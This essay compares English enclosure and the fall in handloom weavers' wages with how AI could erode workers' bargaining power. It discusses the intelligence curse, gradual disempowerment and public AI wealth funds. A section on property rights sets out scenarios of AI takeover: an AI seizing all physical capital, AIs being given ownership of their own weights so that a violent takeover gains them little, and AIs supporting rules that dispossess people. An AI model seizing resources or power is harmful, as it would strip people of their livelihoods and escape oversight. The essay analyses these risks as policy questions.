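*Learning from Ricardo and Thompson* (Acemoglu and Johnson, 2024) finds that handloom weavers' real wages more than halved between 1806 and 1820, while the cotton industry kept growing. According to evidence given to Parliament, a week's earnings bought an average of 281 pounds of food around 1800 and only 103 pounds around 1820. Acemoglu and Johnson blame the power loom, but it can't be the whole explanation, because factories employed only about 11,000 weavers in 1820, while the number of handloom weavers had risen from 184,000 to 240,000 since 1806.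 Weaving was easy to learn, so newcomers probably pushed pay down too.

The weavers had few other ways to earn a living. Acemoglu and Johnson presume that they found it hard to go back to farming, partly because enclosure had left less common land. They say this only in a footnote and give no figures. Shaw-Taylor's findings also suggest that many weavers would have had no grazing rights to go back to.

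David Ricardo's theory of comparative advantage underlies the argument that people can't lose by trading with AI. As a member of Parliament in 1819, he told the House of Commons that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour. Two years later he added a chapter to his main work saying he had changed his mind, and wrote in a letter that if machines could do all the work people did, "there would be no demand for labor".

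Real wages across Britain barely rose until the 1830s, on the price index that Acemoglu and Johnson prefer, though other economists are more optimistic. Pay grew more reliably after about 1850. Acemoglu and Johnson credit new kinds of work, such as railway jobs, and the spread of votes and trade unions. Before 1832 fewer than one man in ten could vote, and workers had no legal right to bargain together. Most adults in a democracy can now vote, unlike the weavers. But when the weavers' grandchildren voted, the country still needed their work, and AI could reduce that need.

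### Living by wages without a cow

Most people today have no plot or common to return to. They are more like the landless labourer at Weston Turville, who had no cow to lose, than the cottager who had one. If they turn down a job, they usually have to find another employer.

AI could therefore hurt them in a different way. Enclosure reduced what a labourer could get if he refused a job, whereas a cheap machine reduces what any employer will pay him to take one. In the earlier example, a labourer's week of work is worth 10 shillings to a farmer, the labourer can gather 4 shillings' worth of furze and food on the common, and the two men split the gain from a deal equally. Suppose a machine can now do the same job for 3 shillings a week.

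| What the labourer gets in a week | Common open | Common enclosed |
|---|---|---|
| **No machine** | 7s in wages | 5s in wages |
| **Machine available for 3s** | 4s from the common | 1s 6d in wages |

Once the machine is available, the farmer won't pay more than 3 shillings. A second farmer won't pay more either, because he can use a machine too. The labourer refuses the job and lives on what he gathers while the common is open, but once it is enclosed, he has to accept a wage somewhere between nothing and 3 shillings.

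Most people today start in the right-hand column, where the common is already gone, so enclosure can't cost them anything more. But the machine cuts their wage from 5 shillings to 1s 6d. With that lower wage, the common would be worth even more to them than it was to the labourer before the machine, as long as nobody wanted the land for more machines.

Many people today have resources that a landless labourer of 1790 lacked. A woman who owns her home has no rent to pay if she loses her job, though she still needs money for food. If her pension fund holds shares in AI companies, it may gain from the same change that put her out of work. She may also be entitled to unemployment benefit. A neighbour who rents and has no savings has only the benefit. As in an enclosed English village, the damage would depend largely on what each household owned before the change.

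### Years instead of centuries

Enclosure took centuries, but AI could change many occupations within a few years. A cottager's son could grow up expecting to work in a town, but a 50-year-old accountant may have little time to retrain, and AI may become able to do the new job too.

A fast change might be easier to resist politically. Parliament enclosed one village at a time, so the people who petitioned against the enclosure at Burton Latimer had no reason to expect help from a village that had kept its common. Millions of people who lost their jobs to AI in the same year could vote together. Kulveit and colleagues worry partly because the change might be gradual. Each step could look like ordinary economic growth, and people might stay comfortable for years while their influence shrank.

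### When owners no longer need workers

Supporters of enclosure such as John Bishton wanted labourers to work more and did not want to do without them. Large farmers needed extra men at harvest, and the Crown needed soldiers.

If AI could do the work of labourers, soldiers and officials, nobody would have these reasons to keep people fed. An owner would also have no reason to take away someone's garden to make him look for work. The owner might still want the land for a data centre, or he might not care what happened to the gardener.

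In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) thinks the closest precedent for the worst outcome is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. That comparison accounts for unneeded labour better than enclosure does, since some settlers wanted the land and had little use for the people living on it. Carvalho considers the worst outcome unlikely but catastrophic.

*The intelligence curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) compares AI with oil. Most governments get their money by taxing people and businesses, so they gain when citizens are healthy and well educated. A government funded by oil has less reason to build schools. Drago and Laine expect AI to weaken the incentive to invest in citizens much further, because an oil state still needs people to staff its army and offices, and its oil will eventually run out.

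Drago and Laine's examples suggest that the outcome also depends on politics. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 a head from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. According to *The Intelligence Curse*, the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog found that autocrats build welfare states when they face a credible threat of revolt. Drago and Laine doubt that such a threat would work against a government with AI surveillance and armed drones.

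Research that Drago and Laine cite found that most countries became less democratic after they discovered oil, but countries that were already fairly democratic did not. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it now has a public fund worth more than $300,000 for each citizen. Its example shows that voters can keep control of a great source of wealth. But Norway gets only about 30 per cent of its government revenue from oil and still depends on taxpayers, so it doesn't show what happens when a government no longer needs its citizens' work.

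Kulveit and colleagues think elections alone may not be enough to make governments listen to people. Governments also listen because they need people to pay taxes, carry out the law and serve as soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI took over these roles, elections might continue while voters had less and less influence over the government. Taxing AI to pay everyone an income would help people to live, but it would also give the government power over them, as it had over people on parish relief, which Parliament restricted in 1834.

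Votes may matter more than this argument implies. Governments already support millions of retired people, partly because retired people vote and partly because younger voters have parents and expect to grow old themselves. Those reasons could still apply if labour were no longer needed. But most pensions depend on the taxes and savings of people who work, and no country has yet had to pay pensions after most other people had stopped earning too.

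Drago and Laine accept that incentives don't determine the future. *The Intelligence Curse* recommends building technology that keeps people economically useful, so that governments and companies still have a reason to invest in them. Acemoglu and Johnson also want AI that gives workers new tasks instead of replacing them. These proposals would preserve the kind of bargaining power that English labourers had even after they lost the common. They would help people less if AI eventually became cheaper than workers at the new tasks as well.

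### Would property rights hold?

The argument that people can always go on without AI assumes that they keep what they own. Some writers think AI systems would have good reasons to let them. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes giving an AI legal ownership of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and of the computing power it needs to exist. An AI whose existence was already secure would gain little from a violent takeover, which would use up resources and might fail. It would also want other AI systems to respect property rules, and seizing human property would weaken the rules that protected AI systems from one another.

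*How to Count AIs* (2026) suggests having AI agents act through companies with human owners, which it calls A-corps. It responds to the worry that this would speed up humanity's loss of power by noting that people could still vote and regulate AI. This answers Kulveit and colleagues only if voting remains effective, which is the point in dispute.

More pessimistic writers doubt that a sufficiently capable AI would need any such bargain. According to *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, such an AI might take over all physical capital and leave people with whatever income it chose, possibly none. The paper assumes the world avoids this outcome, because no tax or benefit could do anything about it.

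English history suggests another danger, that people could lose what they have without anyone seizing it. When Parliament enclosed the commons, it respected legal titles, but it also ended smallholders' power to refuse enclosure and let customary uses disappear. AI systems could likewise respect one another's property, and even most human property, while supporting rules that made it hard for people to keep what they owned.

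Such rules would not have to mention people. Every owner at an enclosure had to fence his land, which cost cottagers far more per acre than it cost large farmers. A tax based on what a data centre would pay for a plot could work the same way. It would apply equally to everyone, but a family with little income might have to sell its home to pay it. If the government shared out the revenue equally, many such families would get back more than they paid, so the tax's effect on them would depend heavily on who controlled the spending.

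### Public shares in AI

Several recent proposals would give people an income from AI whether or not they have a job. In June 2026, Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to give the public a 50 per cent stake in the largest American AI companies. McNeal (2026), in *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, reports that the fund holding this stake would be worth about $7 trillion and pay out 5 per cent a year, or $350 billion, which is about $1,000 for each person in the United States.

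A thousand dollars a year is about $19 a week, which would not let anyone refuse a job for long. To pay each person $15,000 a year at the same 5 per cent rate, the fund would need about $100 trillion. Norway's fund already holds about $300,000 per person, enough to pay that amount, although Norway spends the money through its government budget instead of sending it to individuals. The American fund would grow if AI companies became much more valuable, so the payment might rise just as wages fell.

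In one poll, most Americans wanted AI companies to hand over half their stock (Tilo, 2026, *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses*). In Britain, the MP Liam Byrne has proposed a National AI Dividend Fund that would help pay for AI infrastructure and share the returns. An article in The New Republic argues for making displaced workers part-owners of the machines that replaced them.

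In *Silicon Valley Socialism*, Cameron (2026) argues that AI companies are too unlike the industries behind Norway's oil fund for the same model to suit them. In *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?*, Zuckerman (2026) suggests that OpenAI and Anthropic may want the government as a shareholder for their own protection, including from regulation. The worry about regulation is reasonable, because a government that relied on AI dividends to pay its citizens would lose money whenever it restricted the companies.

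Another problem is who should hold the shares. If each person owned some outright, many would probably sell them in a bad year, as cottagers sold their single acres to large farmers. Arthur Young proposed to prevent such sales by having the parish own the land, but the parish could then have taken it back from the cottagers. A public fund has the same weakness, since a later government could stop the payments.

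For that reason, some writers want to act while governments still depend on people's work. *Position* (2026) proposes that governments pass a tax on tokens (the small units of text that AI models read and write) before they lose their incentive to look after citizens. The paper overstates its evidence by listing Oman among oil states where most people live in abject poverty, when child deaths fell faster in Oman than almost anywhere else. But its advice on timing doesn't depend on that example. While voters still pay most of the taxes, they can demand a share of AI income as a condition of their support, but they would have less to bargain with once they lived on that income.
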